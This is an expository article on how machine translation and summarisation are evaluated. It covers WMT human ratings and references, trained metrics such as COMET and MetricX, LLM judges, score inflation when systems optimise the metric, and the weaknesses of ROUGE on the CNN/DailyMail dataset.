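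The organisers could do the first step only for news, speech and social media, because they had too little text of other kinds. The English literary test consisted of two chapters of one amateur story, and literary text got the highest scores of any domain. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence on literary translation and BLEU, where experts clearly preferred human versions. Kocmi and colleagues suggest two reasons: nobody had selected the stories for difficulty, and raters who look for errors may give high marks to prose that is correct but flat. Speech got the lowest scores, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes, so part of the difficulty came from transcription rather than translation.

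Even with harder texts, the best systems had little room to improve their scores in some languages. On English–Czech, English–Chinese and English–Ukrainian, the top score in each domain averaged about 90 out of 100. For most passages, at least one system produced a translation that scored 90 or more, although no single system did so consistently.

### Human references against machines

In 2025, WMT ranked its professional reference translations alongside the machine output. The reference came first or tied for first in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was the most successful system.

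| Language pair | Reference: score | Reference: rank | Best machine: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 1 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 1 | 85.8 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 1 | 78.8 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 3–4 | 88.7 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 9–12 | 90.7 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 9–11 | 83.4 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 11–13 | 88.4 |

Several of the results that appear to show machines beating professional translators in most large languages are shaky. The organisers gave every rater on a language pair one identical task and correlated their scores. For English–Chinese, with 39 raters, the correlation was only 0.23, and for English–Japanese it was 0.28. One person did all the rating for Czech–German and another for English–Czech, so agreement between raters can't be measured for those pairs. For English–Maasai, raters whose scores had a correlation of 0.17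 gave a professional translation 9.6 out of 100. Either the translation or the rating could be bad, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation checked the errors highlighted in the English–Serbian ratings and found that raters had missed invented words and marked correct passages as wrong. Some raters had highlighted every word of a translation because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of the required Cyrillic, and gave such translations scores anywhere from 10 to 90. The researcher then re-rated nine translations of 40 documents. The human translation did somewhat better than in the official results, but Gemini was still clearly ahead of it.

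The Japanese reference, by contrast, fell when it was re-rated. It was alone in first place at WMT, but among the ten translations that Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues had rated again, it came between third and fifth, depending on how many translations were on the screen. A reference can apparently gain or lose several places when the raters and layout change. In these tables, "human translation" also means one translator's ordinary agency work, done for WMT without the careful editing that a published novel or a sworn translation gets.

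### When the reference is wrong

Reference-based metrics rely on the reference being correct. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tested what happens when it isn't. They first checked how the references ranked in WMT's own MQM ratings. In 2022 and 2023 the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it ranked first in none of three, placing between second and ninth.

They conclude that human references are no longer the best translations available. The three pairs from 2024 are weak evidence for that, and WMT's two MQM pairs in 2025 are evidence against it, since the reference won Japanese–Chinese outright and tied for first in English–Korean. The 2025 ESA results support the conclusion better, though they are noisy. A safer conclusion is that the reference can no longer be assumed to be the best translation in the set.

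Raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. This percentage is not a good guide to quality, because the 2022 English–Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its segments and still ranked first. Three people had rated it, and more raters find more errors.

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues took 705 English passages with good German, Chinese and Korean references. They damaged each reference in seven ways, such as adding typos, leaving part of it untranslated, inserting a "not" or swapping one person's name for another's. They then scored the same system translation against the clean and damaged references and counted how often a metric scored it higher against the damaged one, which a good metric should almost never do.

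For most kinds of damage, the metrics rarely gave the higher score to the translation with the damaged reference. Swapped names were the exception. XCOMET and MetricX, two metrics trained on human ratings, preferred the damaged reference 27% and 23% of the time, and chrF, which counts matching characters, did so 98% of the time. The chrF result is hard to understand, since a translation with the right name should share more characters with a reference that also has the right name, and it should be explained before anyone relies on it. The figures for the trained metrics matter more in practice because researchers choose these metrics to replace BLEU. The trained metrics also preferred a reference in the wrong language 12% to 14% of the time.

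When the researchers used the metrics to rank nine translation systems, swapping names in the references reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems. Real references are not this bad. In the three sets of ratings that record wrong names separately, wrong names made up 3% to 15% of the reference errors. But names matter a great deal in news, and someone who reads only the translation will not notice that one is wrong.

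One response is to make better references. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to start from machine output and correct it, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. In early results from *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic scorer gave corrected translations an average rank of 1.3 over six language pairs, and translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3 over seven. Correcting a machine draft may produce better text, or the scorer may favour text that began as machine output. Only human ratings can distinguish between these explanations.

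For 2026, WMT also planned to have people rate every entry except obviously broken ones. In 2025 it had used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate. Those metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers had used similar metrics as a training signal, first in all but one language pair, but human raters often placed it lower. The organisers presented the 2026 results in Budapest in October, in a paper subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

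### Tests built from known failures

The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects examples that leading systems get wrong instead of sampling ordinary text. Its first version has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages, from 307 contributors, and includes images, audio and video as well as text. Another contributor who knows both languages reviews each example.

To translate the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech, a translator has to notice that the nurses are men and avoid the usual Czech word for "nurse", which is feminine. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word, but the human translator did not.

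Each example comes with one or more written rules, and here the rule is that the word for "nurse" must not imply a woman. An LLM judge checks the translation against the rules, and the translation passes only if it meets all of them. The final score is the percentage of examples that pass. The rules help because an LLM judge without them may miss an error for the same reason that the translating model made it. A judge that would otherwise overlook the nurses' gender can check it when given the rule.

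Scoring by rules also makes the scores easier to interpret than those of raters, because a translation either follows a rule or doesn't. Zouhar, Bafna and their co-authors give an example from WMT's 2026 contest, an English comment on someone "travelling beautifully". The human translator took this to mean a racehorse and wrote that it galloped, but Google Translate used the Czech verb for going on a journey. A human rater gave Google's version 70 and the other three 90 or 100, though nobody can say exactly what a 90 means here. An automatic metric gave Google's version the highest score of the four.

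The benchmark is a poor measure of everyday translation quality, because a translation can pass its rules and still be clumsy in the parts they don't check. Contributors also chose the examples because current models failed on them, so those models are guaranteed a low pass rate, which doesn't measure how often they fail on normal text. Comparisons with later models are biased too, because a new model that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will look like an improvement.

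## Machine translation: trained metrics such as COMET, and LLM judges

Trained metrics avoid BLEU's dependence on shared words by learning from people's ratings of earlier translations. LLM judges do not need this training because they follow written instructions much like those given to human raters.

### How COMET and MetricX learn from ratings

COMET is the best-known trained metric, and researchers often use its 2022 version, COMET-22, as a baseline. It takes three texts: the source, the translation and the reference. A language model called XLM-RoBERTa turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small network then combines the three lists into one score. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its scores ŷ come as close as possible to the human ratings y over N examples:

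loss = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

COMET-22 was trained mostly on human slider ratings from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019. COMET doesn't count shared words, so "the panel passed the spending plan" can score well against the reference "the committee approved the budget". But it also learns the raters' mistakes, and it has little relevant training data for languages and kinds of text that they never rated.

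Google's MetricX works on the same principle with a larger model and more data. The 2025 version starts from Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and trains on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. It trains first on slider ratings adjusted for each rater's strictness, then on a mixture of slider ratings and MQM error counts, with each example labelled as one or the other.

Quality estimation means scoring a translation without a reference. CometKiwi, a reference-free version of COMET, is trained on the same ratings as COMET-22 but compares the translation only with the source. It can therefore score output from a live translation service, where no reference exists, and a bad reference can't distort its scores. However, it can give a high score to fluent text in the wrong language.

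Three simpler metrics, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, are not trained on human ratings. chrF compares runs of up to six characters. If P is the share of the translation's runs that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's runs that occur in the translation, then chrF = 5PR / (4P + R), which gives R more weight. Unlike BLEU, chrF gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending. BERTScore compares word embeddings and matches each word with the closest one in the other text. YiSi-1 does much the same but gives rare words more weight. Both can match "panel" with "committee", but they may also score "rejected" as fairly similar to "approved", because the two words occur in similar sentences.

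### Judges that work from a prompt

GEMBA, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced in 2023, is the standard prompt-based judge for translation. Its first version prompted a large language model for a single score. GEMBA-MQM prompts for a list of errors with their severity and includes a few worked examples. GEMBA-ESA follows the procedure that WMT's human raters now use. The prompt names the target language, which should help the model detect a translation into the wrong language.

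The wording of an LLM judge's prompt matters a great deal, at least for finding errors. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English–Russian translations. The paper measures the judge's agreement with the linguists by F1 score on marked errors, from 0 to 100. With GPT-5.2, the GEMBA-MQM prompt scored 27.0, while the linguists' full guidelines, including short examples of errors, scored 39.3. Without those examples, the full guidelines scored 31.2, less than a brief version (34.2). Adding sample annotations from WMT's raters made the best prompt slightly worse.

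With the newer GPT-5.4, both GEMBA prompts scored about 31, compared with 24.3 for XCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors. The linguists scored 45.5 when compared with one another. WMT's official raters scored 20.6 because they found 12.3% of the errors that the linguists marked.

Popov and colleagues' best setup merged the answers of three models and scored 52.1, higher than the linguists' own agreement. This doesn't make it better than a linguist, because individual quirks cancel out in a merged answer, which can then be closer to the typical linguist than any one linguist is. The prompts also follow the same guidelines as the linguists, which should inflate the models' scores. In choosing the better of two translations, the merged judge agreed with the linguists 69.3% of the time, while the linguists agreed with one another 75.3%.

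### The case for trained metrics before 2025

Most tests up to 2024 favoured trained metrics over BLEU. In Microsoft's comparison of thousands of systems, COMET picked the worse system far less often than BLEU did. WMT's 2024 contest for metrics gave a similar picture, according to Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*. They averaged agreement with human ratings over three language pairs, at both system and segment level:

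| Metric | Average agreement, WMT 2024 |
|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.721 |
| XCOMET | 0.719 |
| GEMBA-ESA (no reference) | 0.711 |
| COMET-22 | 0.688 |
| CometKiwi (no reference) | 0.640 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.630 |
| chrF | 0.608 |
| BLEU | 0.589 |
| Control that sees only the source text | 0.513 |

The best trained metrics outscored the control by nearly three times as much as BLEU did. In 2024, metrics trained on the output of older systems did not fail on translations by large language models, though many people had feared they would.

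However, these tests suited trained metrics. Professional translators rated the English–German and Japanese–Chinese translations using the same procedure as in the previous three contests, and MetricX and XCOMET had been trained on ratings of that kind. The contest also covered only three language pairs, all into major languages.

### What happened in 2025

The 2025 contest was a much harder test. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 scoring systems on 16 language pairs, many of them new to the contest, such as English to Bhojpuri and English to Maasai. Nine of the scorers were baselines, 12 were large language models that the organisers prompted, and 27 came from competing teams. For each language pair, the scorers rated about 20 translation systems on texts that the organisers had chosen to be difficult, using whole paragraphs instead of sentences as segments.

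At system level the organisers used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems A and B, a significance test on the human ratings gives a p-value close to 0 if A is clearly better, close to 1 if B is clearly better, and near 0.5 if nobody can tell. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value, and the metric earns

1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

averaged over all pairs. If the raters' p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.10, the metric earns 0.92. If the metric's is 0.90, because it favours B, it earns 0.12. A metric with no information earns about 0.5.

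At segment level, the organisers took every pair of translations of the same paragraph and counted how often the metric ranked them in the same order as the rater. If the rater gave both translations the same score, the metric's scores also had to be tied. Metrics such as COMET almost never give exactly equal scores, so the method treats very small differences as ties.

The table shows selected results, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references.

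| Scorer | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge using OpenAI's o3 and the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Word embeddings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Word embeddings | 0.770 | 0.553 |
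| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | Trained on ratings, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Source text only | Control | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges ranked highest at system level, while YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore were the top three at segment level. COMET-22 and MetricX-25 ranked below BLEU at both levels. CometKiwi scored 0.526 at system level, little better than a control that is not given the translation.

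The organisers offered several possible reasons for the change. The texts were harder, and the segments were longer, which left fewer of them per language pair. The languages and translation quality also varied more than before. The organisers also checked whether soft pairwise accuracy had caused the change, but replacing it with a simple count of correctly ordered pairs of systems hardly altered the ranking.

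The simple metrics did well partly because most of the references were good enough. The organisers compared language pairs where the human reference had ranked alone in first place with three pairs where it had ranked low. The system-level scores of YiSi-1, chrF, BLEU and BERTScore were about 0.15 lower on the second group, while COMET-22's was only 0.04 lower. Each group had only a handful of pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

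Ties may explain much of the LLM judges' weak segment-level results. The source-only control gives every translation of a paragraph the same score, so its 0.193 should be roughly the share of pairs that the rater scored equal. A metric that ordered translations at random and never produced a tie would be right on half of the remaining pairs, for a score of about 0.40. Claude 4 scored only 0.352, although it was one of the best judges at system level. A model asked for a score out of 100 tends to answer with round numbers, and if it gives two translations a 90 when the rater preferred one, the pair counts as an error. The results for GEMBA-v2, described in "Ten Judgments Are Better Than One", fit this explanation, since combining several answers gives finer scores. It got 0.533 with GPT-4.1 mini, higher than the 0.489 of the larger GPT-4.1.

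Ties can't explain why COMET and MetricX fell behind chrF, because those metrics give finely graded scores. The organisers may have favoured chrF by using it to choose the most varied half of the test set for people to rate, since this selects the paragraphs where chrF finds the most variation. Noisy ratings probably also contributed, but they should lower every metric's results. YiSi-1 leads COMET-22 by only 0.02, so the safest reading is that no current metric orders single paragraphs well. Even YiSi-1 got only 56% of pairs right, where guessing would get 40%.

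### When systems optimise the metric

Many developers now use trained metrics to build the translation systems that the same metrics later score. In quality-estimation re-ranking, a system generates many translations of a sentence, scores them with a metric such as CometKiwi, and keeps the best. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, it keeps the translation that the metric rates as most similar, on average, to the others. Some developers also use a metric as the reward in training.

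These methods can improve translations, but they also inflate the score. Suppose a system writes 16 translations that all have a true quality of 80, and the metric's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 16 such errors averages about 1.77 standard deviations, so the chosen translation will score about 89 on average, although it is no better than the others.

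Using a second metric for the final evaluation helps only if its errors are independent, and two metrics trained on the same WMT ratings probably share many errors. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the second metric will still overrate the chosen translation by 0.6 × 1.77 × 5, or about 5 points. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), Pombal and colleagues call this problem metric interference and find that it also distorts the scores of related metrics that the developers never optimised.

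Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues published an automatic ranking ahead of the human one in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They warned that it might favour systems that re-rank their outputs, and said that the human results would replace it. For most language pairs they averaged five scores: two GEMBA-ESA judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A), MetricX-24, XCOMET and CometKiwi. They included the LLM judges partly to reduce this bias, but the other three scores came from metrics trained on human ratings, and some competitors had used GEMBA as a reward.

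The scores diverged widely for English–Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which its developers had tuned with similar metrics, came first, well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Scorer | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to 0 is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |

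All three trained metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, while both LLM judges favoured Gemini. Human raters often ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT lower, which supports the judges, although the table alone can't show who was right.

Lavie and colleagues tested the effect of tuning by leaving out any translation system that might have been tuned to a metric. COMET-22's system-level agreement with raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756. The figures for BLEU, chrF and GPT-4.1 changed by less than 0.01. Tuning therefore explains much of the trained metrics' poor system-level results that year, but not all, because COMET-22 only drew level with BLEU and stayed behind chrF. Lavie and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis at segment level.

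Correlation doesn't directly measure whether a metric overrates one developer's systems. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2025), von Däniken and colleagues argue that researchers should test separately whether a metric treats all systems alike. This seems right, because a longer test set doesn't remove this bias, and leaderboard readers usually don't know which metrics the competitors used during development.

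Gowda (2026) compressed a Gemma translation model for a WMT contest and used Cometoid, a learned metric, to pick the best of four outputs. The selection raised the model's scores on the 2025 test set, measured mainly with MetricX-24 and cross-checked with CometKiwi. Part of the gain is probably real, but only human ratings could show how much.

### Known weak points

**Unfamiliar text.** Nearly all trained metrics learn from WMT data, so they may do worse on other subjects. Earlier studies often changed the annotators or the translation systems along with the subject, which left the cause of any difference unclear. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues tried to fix this in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* with 18,800 human annotations of error spans. They report that people and metrics disagree on subjects missing from the metrics' training data.

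**Tone and audience.** A translation for a friend should differ from one for a court. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) asked translation models, for example, to write a casual, sarcastic message between two friends. Native speakers of five languages rated 160 translations per language. The table shows how closely each scorer's results correlated with the speakers' ratings of translation quality.

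| Language | XCOMET | chrF++ | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Indonesian | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Ukrainian | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Khmer | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Javanese | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

chrF++ is chrF with word matches added. The researchers report that the older metrics often gave lower scores to translations that followed the instructions. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since the judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, could read the instructions and XCOMET couldn't. But that is also an advantage of LLM judges in practice, because a developer can tell them what a translation is for. Gemini was also judging translations by Google's own Gemma models, and LLM judges can favour output like their own. On tone alone, the judge's correlation with people was lower, between 0.54 and 0.82.

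**Fluent but irrelevant text.** The 2025 contest included challenge sets, collections of examples that other researchers build to expose weaknesses in metrics. One, CoDrift, has 3,326 translations that start correctly and then continue with fluent text that isn't in the source. Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. Such translations would also mislead a reader who doesn't know the source language.

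**Wrong language or script.** Some systems in the 2025 contest translated into standard instead of Egyptian Arabic, or wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet. The organisers tested how well each metric could identify translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100, using the best possible cut-off for each metric. On Serbian, a second human rater reached an F1 of 86%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1, 49% for MetricX-25 and 42% for COMET-22. On Arabic, the second rater reached 98%, while many metrics reached only 76% or 77%, no better than the 76% of the source-only control, which is not given the translation.

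The GAMBIT+ challenge set tests metrics for gender bias, using about 289,000 source texts that name an occupation without giving the person's gender. Each comes with a masculine and a feminine translation that differ only in gender, so an unbiased metric should score both the same. Every metric in the analysis scored the two versions significantly differently, and most favoured the masculine one overall. The feminine version often scored higher for nursing, midwifery and cleaning.

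With so many items, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more. The gap was under 4% for one family of COMET-based metrics and about 70% for rankedCOMET. RankedCOMET converts COMET-22 scores to ranks, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one when many scores lie close together, so the 70% may overstate the bias in COMET itself.

**Languages with little data.** One team contributed about 12,800 human ratings for 11 language pairs in sub-Saharan Africa. Most metrics had a Spearman correlation below 0.4 with the ratings, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlation was about 0.1. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained metric in the test. For the Bhojpuri and Maasai pairs, the WMT organisers had so little confidence in trained metrics and LLM judges that they used chrF++ alone for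 their preliminary ranking, though they acknowledged that it often agrees poorly with human judgements.

### Reading the scores

A COMET difference means little to people used to BLEU, so Lavie and colleagues calculated how large a gap has to be before human raters would probably see it too. For each pair of translation systems, they compared the metric gap with the result of a significance test on the human ratings. A gap of 3.0 BLEU points gave an 80% chance that the raters' preference would be statistically significant. The same chance required a gap of 0.017 for COMET-22, 2.9 for MetricX-25 and 6.1 for GPT-4.1 as a judge.

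Much smaller gaps can be statistically significant on the metric's own scores. For COMET-22, a gap of 0.0041 had an 80% chance of being significant. A paper that reports a significant COMET gain of 0.01 has therefore shown that the gain would probably recur on similar text, but not that readers would notice it. Lavie and colleagues pooled 14 language pairs, so the thresholds are rough guides for any single pair, and they warn against using the thresholds in place of human ratings.

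### The 2026 contest

The organisers changed the task again for WMT26 (2026), which lists 21 language pairs, including English to Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian. It also introduces a test of whether a scorer can identify translations that are free of errors and so could be published without checking. This judgement is more useful to translation companies than a score out of 100, because they need to decide which passages to send to a human editor.

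The scorers also get the new kind of reference, which is either a corrected machine draft or a translation generated and selected automatically. If a reference began as one system's draft, chrF and BLEU may favour systems with similar wording, so a good result for simple metrics would be harder to interpret in 2026 than in 2025.

Machine Translate lists the organisers' findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". If small open models can match the large commercial ones, researchers could keep the exact version of a judge and rerun it years later, as they can with BLEU. A company can change or withdraw a commercial model at any time, and scores from the old version then can't be reproduced.

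## Summarisation: ROUGE and the CNN/DailyMail news dataset

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Chin-Yew Lin released in 2004, scores summaries by their overlap with reference summaries, much as BLEU scores translations. But two good editors may keep different facts from the same article, so a single reference is a weaker standard for a summary than for a translation. For years researchers relied on ROUGE scores from one collection of news stories, CNN/DailyMail, whose reference summaries turned out to be poor.

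### How ROUGE works

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with its reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. As in BLEU, a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. If the summary has c n-grams, the reference has r, and they share m, then

precision = m/c

recall = m/r

F1 = 2m / (c + r)

ROUGE is named for recall, the share of the reference that the summary covers. Recall alone would reward long summaries, so most papers now report F1. ROUGE-L uses the same formulas, but m is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

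Lin (2004) compared ROUGE-L with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 using the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have opposite meanings, but each shares three words and one pair of adjacent words with the reference, so both score 0.75 on ROUGE-1 and 0.33 on ROUGE-2. On ROUGE-L, the first candidate scores 0.75 and the second 0.5, because the second keeps only "the gunman" in the right order.

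### One article, two references

Suppose a local paper reports that the council will close a bridge for repairs and that a free ferry will run until June. One editor summarises it as "the council will close the bridge for repairs". Another thinks readers mostly need to know how to get to work, and writes "commuters can take a free ferry until june". Both are sound summaries. Three systems then produce eight words each:

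| System output | ROUGE-1, bridge reference | ROUGE-2, bridge reference | ROUGE-1, ferry reference | ROUGE-2, ferry reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the council will shut the bridge for repairs | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| B: a free ferry will run during the repairs | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| C: commuters can use a free ferry until june | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

System A ranks first with one reference and last with the other. ROUGE-L doesn't help, since it equals ROUGE-1 in every case here. Averaging ROUGE-1 over both references doesn't help much either. Output B is the only one that mentions both the ferry and the repairs, yet it averages 0.38, while A and C average 0.44.

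### How highlights became references

CNN and the Daily Mail used to publish a few bullet points, called highlights, with their online articles. Researchers first collected these articles in 2015 to test question answering. A year later, another group joined each article's bullets into one paragraph and used it as the reference summary. Nobody had to write new summaries, so the dataset was cheap to build and very large. *Get To The Point* (Abigail See and colleagues, 2017) uses a version with 287,226 articles for training, 13,368 for tuning and 11,490 for testing. The articles average 781 tokens and the reference summaries 56.

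The reference summaries are highlights that editors wrote to go beside an article, and they often make little sense without it. One is about an expensive handbag and doesn't mention the brand until its last sentence. Another ends "click here for the latest manchester united news". Each article has only one reference, so a system that leaves out a detail the editor happened to include gets a lower ROUGE score.

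### Beaten by the first three sentences

The two main kinds of summariser are extractive, which picks sentences from the article, and abstractive, which writes its own. See's group built an abstractive neural network that could also copy words from the article, which helped it with rare names. The group also added a mechanism called coverage to stop it from repeating itself. They compared the network with "lead-3", which takes the article's first three sentences.

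| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural baseline | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |
| Network with copying | 36.44 | 15.66 | 33.42 |
| Network with copying and coverage | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| First three sentences | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |

The difference in ROUGE-L is small enough to be due to chance, but the network clearly did not beat lead-3. The best extractive system of the time beat lead-3 by only a little, and others had tested it on a slightly different version of the data.

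Copying the opening of an article scores well partly because journalists put the most important facts at the top. See and colleagues got higher scores when they gave their network only the first 400 tokens of each article than when they gave it 800. They also blamed ROUGE. The articles average 39 sentences, so there are 9,139 ways to choose three, and many of them would make a decent summary. A system can't predict which facts the editor chose or how the editor phrased them, so on average it does best by copying the opening. For a CNN story whose highlight was "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring", they noted that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a valid summary but would score 0.

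### SummEval: asking experts

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected human ratings of summaries of 100 articles from the CNN/DailyMail test set, generated by 16 neural models published between 2017 and 2019. Eight people rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Five were crowd workers, and three were experts who had written research papers or a thesis on summarisation.

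The crowd workers' and experts' average scores had a correlation close to zero. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four qualities. They scored one containing the words "camera camera camera" only slightly lower on fluency than on the other qualities, while the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency. The experts' final agreement of 0.71 needs some care, because in their first round it was 0.41, lower than the crowd's 0.49. It rose after they reviewed their largest disagreements, when they could see each other's scores.

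The experts also rated Lead-3 well, so its high ROUGE scores in 2017 weren't just a quirk of the metric. The problem was with the systems that overtook it, and the table compares some of their ROUGE scores with the experts' ratings.

| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 39.9 | 36.1 | 4.16 | 4.14 |
| See's network | 39.2 | 36.0 | 3.29 | 3.55 |
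| NEUSUM | 41.3 | 37.7 | 3.22 | 3.82 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 40.6 | 38.1 | 2.38 | 3.52 |
| Bottom-Up | 41.2 | 38.2 | 2.73 | 3.38 |
| CNN/DailyMail references | – | – | 3.26 | 3.77 |

NEUSUM, Fast-abs-rl and Bottom-Up all beat lead-3 on ROUGE by margins that counted as progress at the time, but the experts judged all three worse than lead-3. Fast-abs-rl was trained with ROUGE-L as a reward, which may be why it scores 2 points above lead-3 on ROUGE-L but has such low coherence. Only later large pretrained models, such as BART and Pegasus, matched or beat lead-3 on both qualities.

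The references also did badly. They scored 4.47 for consistency with the article, lower than all but three of the systems. Many contained links and teasers for other stories, which the experts counted as made up because they weren't in the article.

Fabbri's group then tested the metrics, and gave them an advantage that most papers don't have, 11 references per article instead of one. These are the Kendall correlations with the experts' rankings of the systems:

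| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.41 means that ROUGE-1 put about 71% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the experts, where guessing would get 50%. The measure in the last row is the length of the passages that a summary copies from its article, so it needs no reference. It tracks consistency better than the three versions of ROUGE in the table, presumably because a system that copies whole sentences rarely gets the facts wrong. Only ROUGE-3, which counts shared runs of three words, did better, at 0.71. ROUGE may therefore do fairly well on consistency largely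 because it rewards copying, in which case it would be a poor guide for systems that write in their own words.

### Half a point apart

All these correlations are rough because they are based on only 16 systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, calculated a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's correlation on the SummEval data. Computing each system's metric score on all 11,490 test articles, instead of the 100 that people had rated, narrowed such intervals by about half on average.

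The study also examined whether ROUGE had been tested on the kinds of comparisons researchers actually make. In a survey of recent conference papers, the average reported gain on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. The systems in a typical meta-evaluation differ by much more, so ROUGE gets credit for detecting obvious differences. Deutsch and colleagues recalculated the correlations using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by at most 0.5.

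| Human ratings | Systems | All pairs | Pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 25 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

For improvements of the size that papers usually report, ROUGE picked the better system about as often as a coin toss would. The evidence is thin, because only about a fifth of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 systems were that close. A correlation of 0.08 on 24 pairs means ROUGE ordered 13 correctly and 11 incorrectly. The human rankings are also uncertain. The paper estimates that two rankings from different sets of 100 articles would have a correlation of at most about 0.85, and close systems are most likely to swap places. ROUGE may do somewhat better than these figures suggest, but nobody has shown this.

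The high overall figure for REALSumm is also somewhat suspect, because its raters counted how many of the reference's facts each summary contained. The human scores therefore depended on the same references as ROUGE.

Deutsch and colleagues still thought ROUGE had been of some use. It ranks systems correctly when their scores are 5 to 10 points apart, so a long run of small gains probably adds up to better summaries, even if many individual gains aren't real.

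### Missing settings and faulty software

A half-point gain means even less if two papers calculate ROUGE differently. One common option is stemming, which strips word endings before counting, so "killed" becomes "kill" and "the gunman kill police" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score against "police killed the gunman". Researchers can also remove common words such as "the", cut summaries to a fixed length, or report recall instead of F1. If there are several references, they can take the highest score or the average.

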